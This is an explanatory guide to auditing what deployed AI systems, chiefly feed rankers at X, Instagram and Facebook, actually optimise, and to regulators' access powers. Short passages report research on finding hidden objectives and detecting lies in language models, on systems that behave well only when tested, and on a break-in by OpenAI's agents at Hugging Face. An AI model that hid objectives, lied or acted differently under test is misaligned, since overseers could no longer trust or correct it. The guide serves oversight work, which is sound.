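# How to audit what a deployed AI system optimises for

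## What an objective is and how it can be wrong

A regulator or independent reviewer who audits an AI system's objective establishes what quantity the system maximises in use, and whether more of that quantity serves the purpose for which people run the system. Systems that rank posts, select patients for extra care, price goods or steer vehicles each have an objective function, which is the quantity they make as large or as small as possible. Engineers write some objective functions by hand, as formulas, and have a computer learn others from examples.

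Auditing a system's objective is different from testing its accuracy, which means comparing its predictions with what later happened. A model can predict well and still do harm because it predicts slightly the wrong thing. Since one formula handles every case, the harm tends to fall on the same people each time, and averages hide it. If a new system serves 95 users in 100 a little better than its baseline (the earlier method, human or automated, it is compared with) but fails the other five every day, the overall figures may well show an improvement.

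### From a purpose to a score

The operator of a social media feed may want to show readers posts they find worthwhile, but it records likes, comments and viewing times, not whether readers found the posts worthwhile. A construct is the thing one wants to know or improve, here the worth of a post to its reader. A target is the recorded variable that a model learns to predict, and a proxy is a measurable variable that stands in for a construct. A like in this feed is both a target and a proxy because the model predicts it and the operator treats it as a sign of worth.

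When a reader opens the app, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts, for each one, the probability that this reader will like it, comment on it, and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, the number that fixes how much that component counts, and adds up the results:

S = Σ wᵢpᵢ = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

S is the post's score, pᵢ the predicted probability of outcome i, and wᵢ the weight on that outcome. The software also applies limits, such as filtering out spam or lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author. It shows the highest-scoring posts in descending order. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) traces this routine from product displays on shopping sites to social media timelines. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) lists Meta, LinkedIn, Microsoft, X, Snapchat, Pinterest and Spotify among the companies that state or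 suggest that they use such a weighted sum.

The ranking depends heavily on the weights. In an invented example, two posts are candidates for the top of a feed, and a like has a weight of 1.

| | P(like) | P(comment) | Score at comment weight 3 | Score at comment weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Post B | 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

With a comment weight of 3, A leads by 0.13 to 0.12. With a weight of 5, B leads by 0.16 to 0.15, and at 4 the two tie. The posts, the reader and the predictions are the same throughout, so no test of predictive accuracy could show which order is right. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) distinguish predicting reactions, which is a forecasting task, from setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgement by the platform. They studied X, formerly Twitter, which gave a reply a weight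 of 13.5 and a like 0.5 in the algorithm it published in 2023. In the weights X published in August 2026, a reply has a weight of 5.0, so it fell from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. Both ratios are above 4, the tie point in the invented case, so B would lead under either.

A large weight does not by itself mean a large influence, because what enters the score is the weight multiplied by the probability. According to Social Media Today, a share in which the user copies the post's link carries about 20 points in X's current code, 40 times a like. Few readers copy links, however, so the product may still be small. The same confusion lay behind a claim that one report of a post cancels 468 likes, which people derived by dividing a weight of 234 by 0.5. A blog post, JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, explains the mistake: the weights multiply the predicted probability that this viewer will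 report the post, and the formula does not count reports that have already come in. (The post rests on an AI-assisted reading of the repository, so an auditor would want to check its figures against the code.)

Adding components also lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. Li and Gao argue that this lets a post rise on quick reactions such as likes when the model predicts few thoughtful ones such as replies. For job recommendations, by contrast, *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) derives an optimal score that is the product of the probability that the person applies, the probability that they are hired if they apply, and the expected benefit of a successful application. If any one of these is near zero, the score is near zero, however attractive the job looks otherwise.

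### Purpose, written objective and effective objective

The stated purpose of a system is what the operator or the law says it is for in ordinary words, such as helping people find work. The written objective is the formula in the code or the documentation. The effective objective is what the deployed system maximises, given its weights, limits, later rules and tuning. The written objective can differ from both the stated purpose and the effective objective, and an auditor who reads only the formula will miss the second difference.

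X is the best documented case. When the company first released its code in 2023, the engagement formula was missing, as the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan pointed out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* He wrote that the platform changed the formula's weights often, stored them apart from the code, and had to publish them separately. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traced the 2025 version of the code and found 13 points at which the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. Even a number in the released code may differ from the one in use. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, but the live system may override this default. In August 2026, X released the parameters that weigh the signals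 but held back the systems that use its language model, Grok, to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Kumari reported in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*.

Rules that run after the sum can reverse its ranking. Suppose post B comes from an account the reader does not follow, so the 0.75 discount applies. At a comment weight of 5, the sum puts B (0.16) ahead of A (0.15), but the discount lowers B to 0.12, so the deployed system shows A first. B would regain the lead only if the comment weight exceeded 11. JOPR counts five such adjustments in X's current code, including a boost for some little-seen posts and a reduction that grows with each further post by the same author.

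Tuning is harder to see, because it doesn't change the formula's form. *Baseline and Incremental* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta ranks the Instagram feed. The score is a weighted sum of engagement predictions (the live version also multiplies some groups of terms). Meta sets the weights by online Bayesian optimisation, in which software tries settings on live traffic, estimates how a chosen measure responds, and uses the estimate to pick the next settings. Meta tunes towards a few "north-star metrics", its leading measures of success. The likes and comments in the formula are therefore partly a means of raising those metrics, so an auditor has to ask what the metrics are. Chen and colleagues report that launches of their method across Meta's apps raised sessions and daily active users.

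Equal weights can also have unequal effects. On Instagram, the predicted probability of a like has a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's own past rate of liking, so much of the prediction reflects the viewer's habits rather than the post. For a viewer who often likes posts, the like term therefore adds more to the score of every candidate post.

### Four faults that look alike

A reader who sees the wrong post at the top of a feed cannot tell why it is there. The cause may be a random prediction error, a programming fault, a flawed objective, or an objective that works as intended but that the reader dislikes. An auditor who mistakes one cause for another will recommend the wrong fix.

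Every predictive system makes random errors. If the true probability of a comment on B is 0.020 and the model estimates 0.014 for one reader, then B scores 0.13 at a weight of 5 and falls below A. For the next reader, the estimate may be too high. Random errors go in both directions, and better models or more data reduce them. A systematic error recurs in the same direction for the same kind of case, so more data does not average it out. If the model underestimates the probability of a comment on every post in a minority language, the auditor should look for a cause in the data, the code or the objective.

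A programming fault makes software do something its designers did not intend. For example, code that applied the 0.75 discount twice would give B an unintended score of 0.09. Some of these faults are mathematical. Chen and colleagues describe a common error that engineers make when they turn a term that promotes strong posts into one that demotes weak ones. The promoting term grows with the predicted probability. A penalty built the same way shrinks towards zero as the prediction does, so it has the least effect on the posts with the lowest predictions, which are the ones it should demote. The program runs without an error message, so only someone who knows what the penalty is meant to do will notice. The fix is a penalty whose size does not depend on the prediction.

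Debugging cannot fix a flawed objective, because the code can match the formula and the predictions can be excellent while the formula rewards the wrong thing. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019) describes a hospital risk score that accurately predicted medical costs, although its purpose was to find patients in need. The paper attributes the fault to the objective, not to the data or the prediction procedure. In the feed, post B may attract comments because readers quarrel under it. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* reports research that compared users' stated values with those in the posts they saw. Posts from accounts that users followed reflected their values, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify expressed values that, overall, conflicted with theirs. This correlation does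 not show that the reply weight is the cause, but it gives an auditor a reason to doubt that a reply is a sign of worth. It is also hard to reconcile with Li and Gao's treatment of replies as the thoughtful kind of engagement. When the objective is wrong, a more accurate model can make the feed worse, because it finds the quarrelsome posts more reliably.

People can also disagree about what a system's objective should be. The standard case is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in its false positives, meaning people marked as likely to reoffend who then did not. The developer answered that the scores satisfied a different standard, calibration, under which a given score corresponds to the same rate of reoffending in each group. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani,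 Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) notes that an auditing tool confirmed both claims, each under its own definition of fairness. An auditor can set out such a disagreement and the figures on each side, but has no technical ground for calling the system broken. The choice between standards belongs to whoever has authority over the system's purpose, which may be a legislature, a court or the operator.

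### Where an objective goes wrong

Flaws in an objective tend to turn up in a handful of places.

- The target may be a poor proxy for the construct. Hsu and colleagues give the example of a job site whose goal is confirmed hires but whose models predict views, clicks and applications.
- The weights may put sensible components in the wrong proportion, or in a proportion that suits only some people. Hsu and colleagues show that a single set of weights for all users tends to fit the preferences of the majority group.
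- The horizon, the length of time over which the objective counts outcomes, may be too short or too long; scores that rank patients for donor organs, for instance, have to fix how many years of survival count.
- A limit may be missing, so that the system gains on one component at the expense of something that no component protects.
- The reward may be learned, and learned badly. Developers of chatbots often train a reward model on people's judgements of outputs and then use its scores as the objective for training another model, which can pick up whatever the first model got wrong.

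### Who audits, and in what order

Regulators audit under legal powers. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act covers platforms with more than 45 million monthly users and, according to Bekavac and Mayer, entitles regulators to demand an explanation of a recommender system's design and logic. Auditors paid by the operator usually work under contract, with whatever documents and controlled access the contract allows, and the fee gives them a reason not to press too hard. Outside researchers, journalists and civil society groups are the most independent but usually have the least access. They mostly have black-box access, meaning they see only inputs and outputs. White-box access extends to the code, parameters or internal states, and Vadlamani and colleagues associate it chiefly with the operator's own teams and, in some cases, regulators. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176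 algorithm-auditing studies, only one of which inspected source code directly.

Any auditor first needs access to the system's weights, settings and logs, because without them they can only guess at the objective. The auditor then reconstructs the effective objective from those records and the system's behaviour, compares its target with the stated purpose, and finally examines the weights, the horizon and any missing limits. Much of this can be done on paper and with past data.

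Measuring a system's effects on people requires a live comparison, so the operator keeps a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays on a different version of the system. The average difference between the groups can hide a few people who lose every time, so the auditor also looks for errors concentrated in certain kinds of case. Learned objectives need separate methods because they have no formula to read. When the auditor finds a flaw, they report it, the operator corrects it, and the auditor retests the whole system, not just the part that changed. Meta tunes Instagram's weights jointly, as Chen and colleagues point out, so adding a term disturbs the setting of every other.

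## Getting access: the evidence needed and the powers to obtain it

Each question in an audit needs its own evidence, and the operator holds most of it. The auditor therefore has to know what to ask for and what entitles them to it.

| Audit question | Evidence | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| What do the operator's staff want the system to achieve? | Design documents, launch reviews, team targets | Internal documents and interviews |
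| What does the running formula reward? | Code, weights, limits and the settings now in force | White-box |
| What do the models learn to predict? | Training targets, labelling rules, samples of training data | White-box, or a controlled view of the training data |
| For whom does the system go wrong? | Decision logs joined to later outcomes | Records of individual cases, without names |
| What does tuning push upwards? | Results of internal experiments, and the launch decisions that followed | Internal records |
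| Does the live system match all of this? | Responses to live queries | Black-box, through test accounts or an interface for automated queries |

Anyone with an account can try the live queries in the last row. The rest depends on the operator's cooperation or on a legal power.

A request also has to name the product. Meßmer and Degeling (2023) point out in *Auditing Recommender Systems* that YouTube has at least six features that recommend content, including the homepage, search and autoplay, each with its own development team and objectives. An operator could truthfully answer a request for "the algorithm" with the code for just one of them. The request should also give the versions and the period, and ask for the live settings as well as the code, since the live settings can differ from those in the code.

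### Six ways to inspect a platform

The usual starting list of methods comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), written for regulators about to gain inspection powers. In five of its six methods, auditors observe a platform from outside. In a user survey, they ask people about their experience. In a scraping audit, software clicks through pages and records what appears, and in an API audit, a program requests data through an interface the platform provides. A sock-puppet audit uses programs that pose as users, and a crowd-sourced audit uses real users who record what they see, for instance with a browser extension.

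All five methods can show what a platform does to people, but they reveal its objective only indirectly. The Institute recommends the sixth method, the code audit, for finding out what a machine-learning system optimises. The auditor reads the code or a plain-English account of it. The Institute acknowledges that this method also has drawbacks. Codebases are so large that individual engineers rarely understand every part, and a system's effects are hard to see from its code.

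An audit of an objective badly needs the operator's decision logs and the results of its internal experiments, but the list has no separate category for either. The Institute did warn that a technical audit is not enough alone and that regulators also need interviews, company policies and records of how staff apply those policies.

### How much access an audit needs

Researchers disagree about how much an auditor can learn from queries alone. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that queries can miss failures that only rare inputs trigger, and give little help in tracing a failure to its cause. An auditor who has the model's parameters can search for such inputs systematically, examine internal states, and retrain the model to bring out behaviour that ordinary tests miss. The paper also calls for access to information beyond the model itself,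 such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite an exercise that supports this view. A team with a model's parameters and training data found a hidden objective that a team with only query access missed. Goyal, Cen and Ho also tested, more broadly, whether an auditor can make up for a lack of access with more queries or computing power. They trained small neural networks, which they call probes, to carry out audits, and varied three resources.

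The first resource was access to the audited model. At the lowest level, the probe received only the model's output. The next level added the raw score behind that output (for language models, the probabilities of the words). Further levels added the model's hidden layers, the intermediate stages of its calculation, starting with the one nearest the output. Goyal and colleagues measured data by the number of queries and compute by the number of parameters in the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random seeds, on three tasks.

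One task was to estimate a group gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's prediction for a person with features x, A is the person's group, and E is the average. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data and deliberately gave them gaps of different sizes. The probes made between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

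The result for manipulation was very different. In manipulation, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen because that response is plausible but wrong. The probe's ability to tell these responses from honest ones is measured by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across 1,500 classifiers, probes given only the yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, access to the raw score raised AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06, the first hidden layer by 0.05, and the middle layer by almost nothing. More queries stopped helping after about 100 per model.

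The third task was to detect lies by four language models, which had between 24 billion and 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With one hidden layer, 100 transcripts gave an AUROC of 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 from 3,000 transcripts without access to hidden layers. The probes generalised poorly. With all the data and full access, they averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, and more training data often lowered the second figure.

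Simulated audits of small classifiers leave many questions unanswered. The classifiers took five numbers as input and had fewer than 900 parameters, so the largest probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. A platform's ranking models would be larger than the probes. The gap probes also learned from 1,155 classifiers whose gaps the researchers already knew, and no auditor has a thousand hospital risk scores with known gaps to train a probe on. The experiment did not vary access to documents, logs, code or training data, and none of its tasks involved identifying what a model was optimising.

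The finding on group gaps should carry over best. A gap is by definition a difference between two averages of outputs, so enough outputs will reveal it whatever the size of the model. If an operator refuses to open its model, a regulator looking for such a gap can reasonably accept more queries or fuller logs instead. These would be a poor substitute if the regulator wanted to know the weights a feed uses to rank posts. Doubling every weight leaves the order of the posts unchanged, so an auditor who sees only the order could at best work out the ratios between the weights, and would need the underlying predictions even for that.

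### Powers under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives some groups more access than others, and the public gets the least. Article 27, in the text the Council of the EU published in 2022, requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The article doesn't require numbers, so a platform could state that replies count for more than likes without saying whether the ratio is 10 or 27.

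Paid auditors get much more access. Article 37 requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises, and answer their questions. The audit firm must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, may not audit it for more than ten years in a row, and may not take a fee that depends on the result. However, these auditors assess whether the company has met its obligations under the Act and its voluntary commitments, so a feed whose objective serves its purpose badly could still pass unless the flaw was also a breach. If the auditors cannot examine something, their report must explain why. The company may remove confidential information from the published version, but regulators receive the whole report.

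Regulators have the strongest powers. Under Article 40 of the DSA, the European Commission or the national regulator where a platform has its EU base can demand the data it needs to check compliance. They can also require the platform to explain its algorithms and how it tests them. *DSA Recital 96* gives data on the accuracy and testing of recommender systems as an example of what a regulator may request. Article 69 allows Commission officials to enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff, and demand access to and explanations of its algorithms and data handling. They may bring outside experts. Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms to monitor compliance without waiting for an inspection.

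Outside researchers have two routes, both under Article 40. The simpler one covers data publicly visible on the platform, but even here the Weizenbaum Institute reports inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data in the first year. The other gives "vetted researchers" access to internal data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. Their research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which include threats to fundamental rights, elections and public health, so a researcher who wants to examine a system's objective must link it to such a risk.

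Detailed rules for this route have applied since October 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data researchers can request. Several match rows of the table above: the posts each user saw and how they reacted, the data behind personalised recommendations, the results of A/B tests (experiments that compare two versions of a feature), and changelogs. Platforms must publish a catalogue of their data, but researchers may ask for items not in it.

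The time limits for getting access add up to about eight months, not counting the time the platform gets to hand over the data. The national regulator has 80 working days to decide on an application, and longer in justified cases. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has another 15 to rule on them. A platform that still objects can propose mediation, which can add as many as 65 working days if the regulator agrees to take part.

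Few researchers have got far along this route. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes an application for data from TikTok, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. Two of the applicants had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure. On 19 February 2026, Ireland's regulator turned the application down on five of seven points, including proof of the applicants' status as researchers, independence from commercial interests, and data security.

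The Irish regulator matters most because it supervises 15 of the 25 largest services, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What's Next*. In its survey of prospective applicants, 103 of 116 researchers planned to apply for data access within the first year. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them. For now, an auditor should use this route for long studies rather than to examine a suspected flaw quickly.

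### The AI Act, and rules outside the EU

The Digital Services Act does not cover a bank's credit model or a hospital's triage software. The EU's AI Act classes many such systems as high-risk, including those that employers use in hiring. Annex IV of that Act requires the provider's technical documentation to state what the system is designed to optimise for and how relevant its different parameters are. An auditor can compare this written objective, which the provider has approved, with what the deployed system does.

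Under Article 74, an authority can access source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It must also first have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. An auditor who wants the weights early would do better to ask for them as part of the documentation.

Providers do not have to meet these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products, because an amending law postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

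The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 was still a draft when the Ada Lovelace Institute wrote its survey. The Act lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, demand information from online services, require a demonstration or test of how an algorithm works, commission a report from an outside expert, and inspect premises. These powers support the Act's duties on illegal content and the protection of children. They would cover a feed that promotes self-harm to teenagers, but probably not one that only wastes adults' time.

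China's rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require services that can shape public opinion to register their algorithms with the authorities and submit a self-assessment. Every provider must tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of its recommendations, and must review its models regularly. The rules also forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so they regulate the objective itself. Officials may inspect providers, who must supply technical support and data. The rules give outside researchers no comparable right of access.

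The United States has no general law that entitles a regulator to learn what an AI system optimises. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents when it investigates a company, and courts can order disclosure in a lawsuit. Since 2023, New York City has enforced a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools, but these audits compare results for different groups and do not have to identify what the tool optimises. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these incidents so narrowly that a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face did not have to be reported. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, proposes audits for companies that build the most advanced models.

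### The operators' case, and the answers to it

Operators have good reasons to resist giving auditors access. A rival could use their weights and experiment results, which reflect years of tuning. Decision logs record what people read, what they bought or what illnesses they had. Even query access carries risks. Goyal and colleagues point to research in which outsiders used it to work out a model's characteristics, extract its training data, copy its abilities into another model, or get round its safeguards. Spammers who know how a feed scores posts can also write posts that score well.

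Under the European Commission's rules for researchers, commercial secrecy does not automatically justify refusing access, though it may lead to stricter conditions. Auditors usually analyse the data in a secure room, physical or virtual, and cannot take it away. The room's operator must give each researcher a personal login, keep records of who did what, and provide enough computing power for the research. Computing power matters because, in Goyal and colleagues' group-gap task, the size of the probe mattered more than access to the model.

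To protect privacy, the operator can replace names in the logs with random codes. Each person should keep the same code throughout, so that the auditor can check whether errors repeatedly fall on the same people. The auditor also needs some personal characteristics, such as age band or language, to find out which groups do badly. These details can identify a person even without a name, particularly in a small group, so the coded logs should still be kept in a secure room.

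The security objection is weaker for weights than for systems that detect abuse. X has already published its weights without publishing those systems. In most audits, a few reviewers can examine the weights under a duty of confidentiality, so the weights don't have to be published.

Some AI companies favour embedded reviewers, outsiders who work inside the company with deep access. This addresses much of the concern about leaks, but it lets the company set the terms. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and they had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. An auditor examining a system's objective under similar terms could not test whether the live system behaves as the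 documents describe. At a minimum, embedded reviewers need the right to choose their own questions, query the deployed system and publish their conclusions.

### Checking that the evidence is genuine

An operator that wants to mislead an auditor can supply an old version of the code, remove awkward cases from the logs, or run a system that behaves well only when tested. Vadlamani and colleagues cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which the carmaker's software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Honest mistakes are probably more common than deception. For example, a company that runs hundreds of experiments at once may struggle to work out which settings a particular user had on a given day.

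The auditor first establishes which version of the system the evidence describes. Deployment records show what code, models and settings the operator put into service, and when. The auditor calculates a hash of each supplied file, which is a short string of characters that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches the one in the deployment records, the file is almost certainly the one recorded, though the records may be wrong.

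The auditor next recomputes past decisions by feeding the inputs recorded in the decision log into the supplied code and comparing the resulting scores with the logged ones. For instance, Post B in the invented feed should score 0.12 after the discount for accounts the reader does not follow. If the logged score is 0.16, the live system did not apply the discount. Some mismatches have innocent causes, such as an experiment that gave certain users different weights, so the auditor also needs a record of which users were in which experiments.

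The auditor should choose these entries at random rather than accept the operator's selection. If a fraction f of the entries are false, the probability that a sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If one entry in 100 is false, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one false entry. Sampling cannot reveal entries the operator has deleted, so the auditor also compares the number of entries with an independent count, such as traffic or billing records.

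An operator could still falsify the code and the logs consistently, so the auditor needs observations that the operator did not supply. Sock puppets and volunteers can record what the live service shows them, and the auditor can later request the log entries for the same accounts and times. If the operator cannot identify these accounts, it has to make every false entry convincing or risk a mismatch with the recordings. Reported outputs alone offer little protection, since the probes in Goyal and colleagues' manipulation task could not distinguish swapped predictions from real ones.

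Internal documents provide a further check. An engineer who argued for a new weight had to tell colleagues which measure it would raise, and was not writing for an auditor. The auditor can compare such memos with the official account and question the people who wrote them. In the EU, the Commission can fine a platform that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. Since operators change weights often, the auditor should repeat the recomputation on unannounced dates.

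## Establishing what the system actually optimises

Once the auditor knows the evidence is genuine, they can work out the effective objective, which no single document is likely to contain. The company's publicity or a law states the system's purpose, engineers write the formula, a settings file holds the weights, and other code changes the ranking afterwards. Managers then approve or reject each new version by its effect on some measure of success, so which formula stays in use depends on that measure.

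### Reconciling five records

The auditor collects five records, all for the same product and the same dates:

1. the stated purpose, in the operator's or the legislator's own words;
2. the written formula, with a definition of each outcome it counts (a "click" may mean any click, or only one followed by ten seconds of reading);
3. the weights in force, including those in experiments;
4. every filter, boost and discount that acts before or after the formula;
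5. the launch measure, by which the operator approves new versions, with the experiment results behind recent approvals.

The fourth record is the easiest to get wrong, because the relevant code may be scattered across dozens of services. Bekavac and Mayer faced about 615,000 lines when they audited X's 2025 release, so they started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to its source or to a missing piece. They found that a reply from an account the viewer doesn't follow has its score multiplied by 0.75 twice, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. Someone who read only the formula would overstate the final score by 78 per cent.

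They also checked whether the running product still used each piece of code. X had left parts of its 2023 system in the release, including references to 17 old engagement weights that the 2025 timeline never reads. Without this check, an auditor could analyse a formula that X no longer uses.

To reconcile the records, the auditor writes the effective objective as a single statement. For the invented feed, it might read: "The feed ranks posts by predicted likes plus five times predicted comments, with scores cut by a quarter for posts from unfollowed accounts, and the operator adjusts these numbers to increase daily sessions." The auditor then tests each part. Recomputed scores should match the logged ones, the operator should be able to explain how a comment weight of 5 serves the stated purpose, and recent launches should have raised sessions. If something doesn't fit, the auditor asks the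 responsible engineer to explain it, then tests the explanation too.

### Why the launch measure is part of the objective

Code and weights show how a system ranks items now, but not what the operator will change later or why the weights have their current values. Hsu and colleagues report that in large recommenders, a product manager is usually responsible for a higher-level measure, such as engagement or network growth, and chooses outcomes to predict that seem plausible proxies for it. Staff then tune the weights in live tests, by trial and error or by Bayesian optimisation.

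Optimisation therefore happens at two levels. The software picks the posts with the highest weighted sum, and the operator picks the weights that most improve the launch measure. Suppose the operator of the invented feed tries comment weights of 3 and 5, each on a random group of readers. With a weight of 5, readers open the app more often but rate the feed as less worthwhile. If the operator launches that version, it has prioritised how often readers open the app over how worthwhile they find the feed, and the formula does not record that choice.

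Bayesian optimisation, which Meta uses for Instagram, automates that choice. Let f(w) be the launch measure when the feed runs with weights w, and f* the best value so far. In a common version of the method, the software next tries the weights with the highest expected improvement, given what earlier tests suggest about f:

EI(w) = E[max(f(w) − f*, 0)]

If one setting has an even chance of beating the best result by 2 points or falling 2 points short, its expected improvement is 1, because a shortfall counts as zero. A setting certain to beat the best result by 0.5 has an expected improvement of 0.5, so the software tries the riskier one first. The calculation doesn't include any check that a weight is reasonable, so if a comment weight of 50 raised f the most, the search would tend towards 50.

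Simulations by Hsu and colleagues show how much depends on f. On four datasets, three public and one artificial, they searched for weights that would raise users' average benefit, and then for weights that would raise both the average and the equality between groups of users. Both searches used the same scoring formula, but the second gave significantly more equal results on all four datasets. The mechanism should carry over to a real platform, but the size of the effect may not, because the users were simulated and the researchers had assigned their preferences.

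The retrieval model, which cuts millions of items to hundreds or thousands before any scoring, can have yet another objective. Hsu and colleagues note that engineers often judge it by a single outcome, such as clicks. A job that people would apply for but rarely click on may therefore never reach the scoring formula, however much weight the formula gives to applications. The auditor should find out what the developers trained and tested the retrieval model to do.

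Many operators approve a new version only if it raises one measure without making several others, such as complaints or revenue, much worse, so they can fairly object that a launch measure is only a check. The auditor can find out which measure takes priority from past decisions in which the measures conflicted. If sessions rose and readers' ratings fell in 20 experiments, and the operator launched 18 of those versions, then sessions probably outrank ratings, whatever the official policy. The launch memos will show whether some of the 18 had another justification, such as fixing a security fault.

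### Facebook's internal documents

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". Three years later, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal documents, revealed how the company counted these interactions. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. Multipliers adjusted these points according to how closely the people were connected.

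The stated purpose and the written objective had the same name, so an auditor would have needed to see the points assigned to each type of interaction. A long, furious comment could count for as much as 30 likes, because the scale did not distinguish quarrels from conversations.

The documents also gave evidence of the measure the company used to decide which changes to launch. Staff had proposed removing a boost for posts that long chains of people were likely to reshare. According to Hagey and Horwitz, a manager reported after a meeting with Zuckerberg in 2020 that the company would not launch the change broadly if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions. By then the score for these interactions had become a target that could block a change to the feed, which no one could have learned from the ranking code alone.

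Even leaked weights go out of date. Merrill and Oremus reported in the Washington Post's *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021) that Facebook had cut the weight of the angry emoji in stages until it reached zero in September 2020. An auditor who applied the 2018 weights to a feed from late 2020 would have wrongly attributed some of its ranking to angry reactions.

### What X published and what it left out

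X has released its ranking code several times, and the contents have varied a good deal. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics explained in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* that, besides the engagement formula, the main code in 2023 lacked model weights and data.

People still disagree about the engagement weights, which X put in a separate documentation file. CSMaP reported that a reply counts as much as 27 retweets. In Li and Gao's figures, a reply counts as much as 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets if a like counts half as much as a retweet. One of the figures may be a mistake, or they may come from different versions of the file, which X changed soon after publishing it, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. An auditor can avoid this problem by recording the raw weights and their dates instead of ratios.

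The 2025 release named 30 weights and set them all to zero by default, with the real values stored elsewhere. With those defaults, every post scores zero. Bekavac and Mayer found that 22 of the weights can range from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code doesn't determine whether the outcomes they apply to raise or lower a post's score.

In January 2026, X published a rewritten system but withheld the weights for "security reasons", Dataconomy reported. The documentation for its May update (X, 2026) gives the scoring formula, a weighted sum of 15 predicted outcomes ranging from likes to reports, but not the values of the weights. X also says there that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, and that the system now relies mainly on a model derived from Grok. People still choose the weights on the model's 15 predictions, and the same document lists adjustments for unfollowed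 accounts and repeated authors. In *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* (2026), the developer Roberg found that the May code did not compile and that more than sixty named parameters were missing.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights on 13 August 2026. X's head of product told TechCrunch, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that outsiders can also run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. Running the systems is more useful to an auditor than having the code alone, because it allows controlled tests.

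Such tests matter because a preference can move from the formula into a model. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of posts from paying "Blue" accounts by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 timeline no longer applied these boosts but still used the author's paid status as an input to the ranking model. If the model predicts more replies to paying users, their posts will rank higher without any visible boost. To measure this effect, an auditor would score the same posts twice, changing only the author's status.

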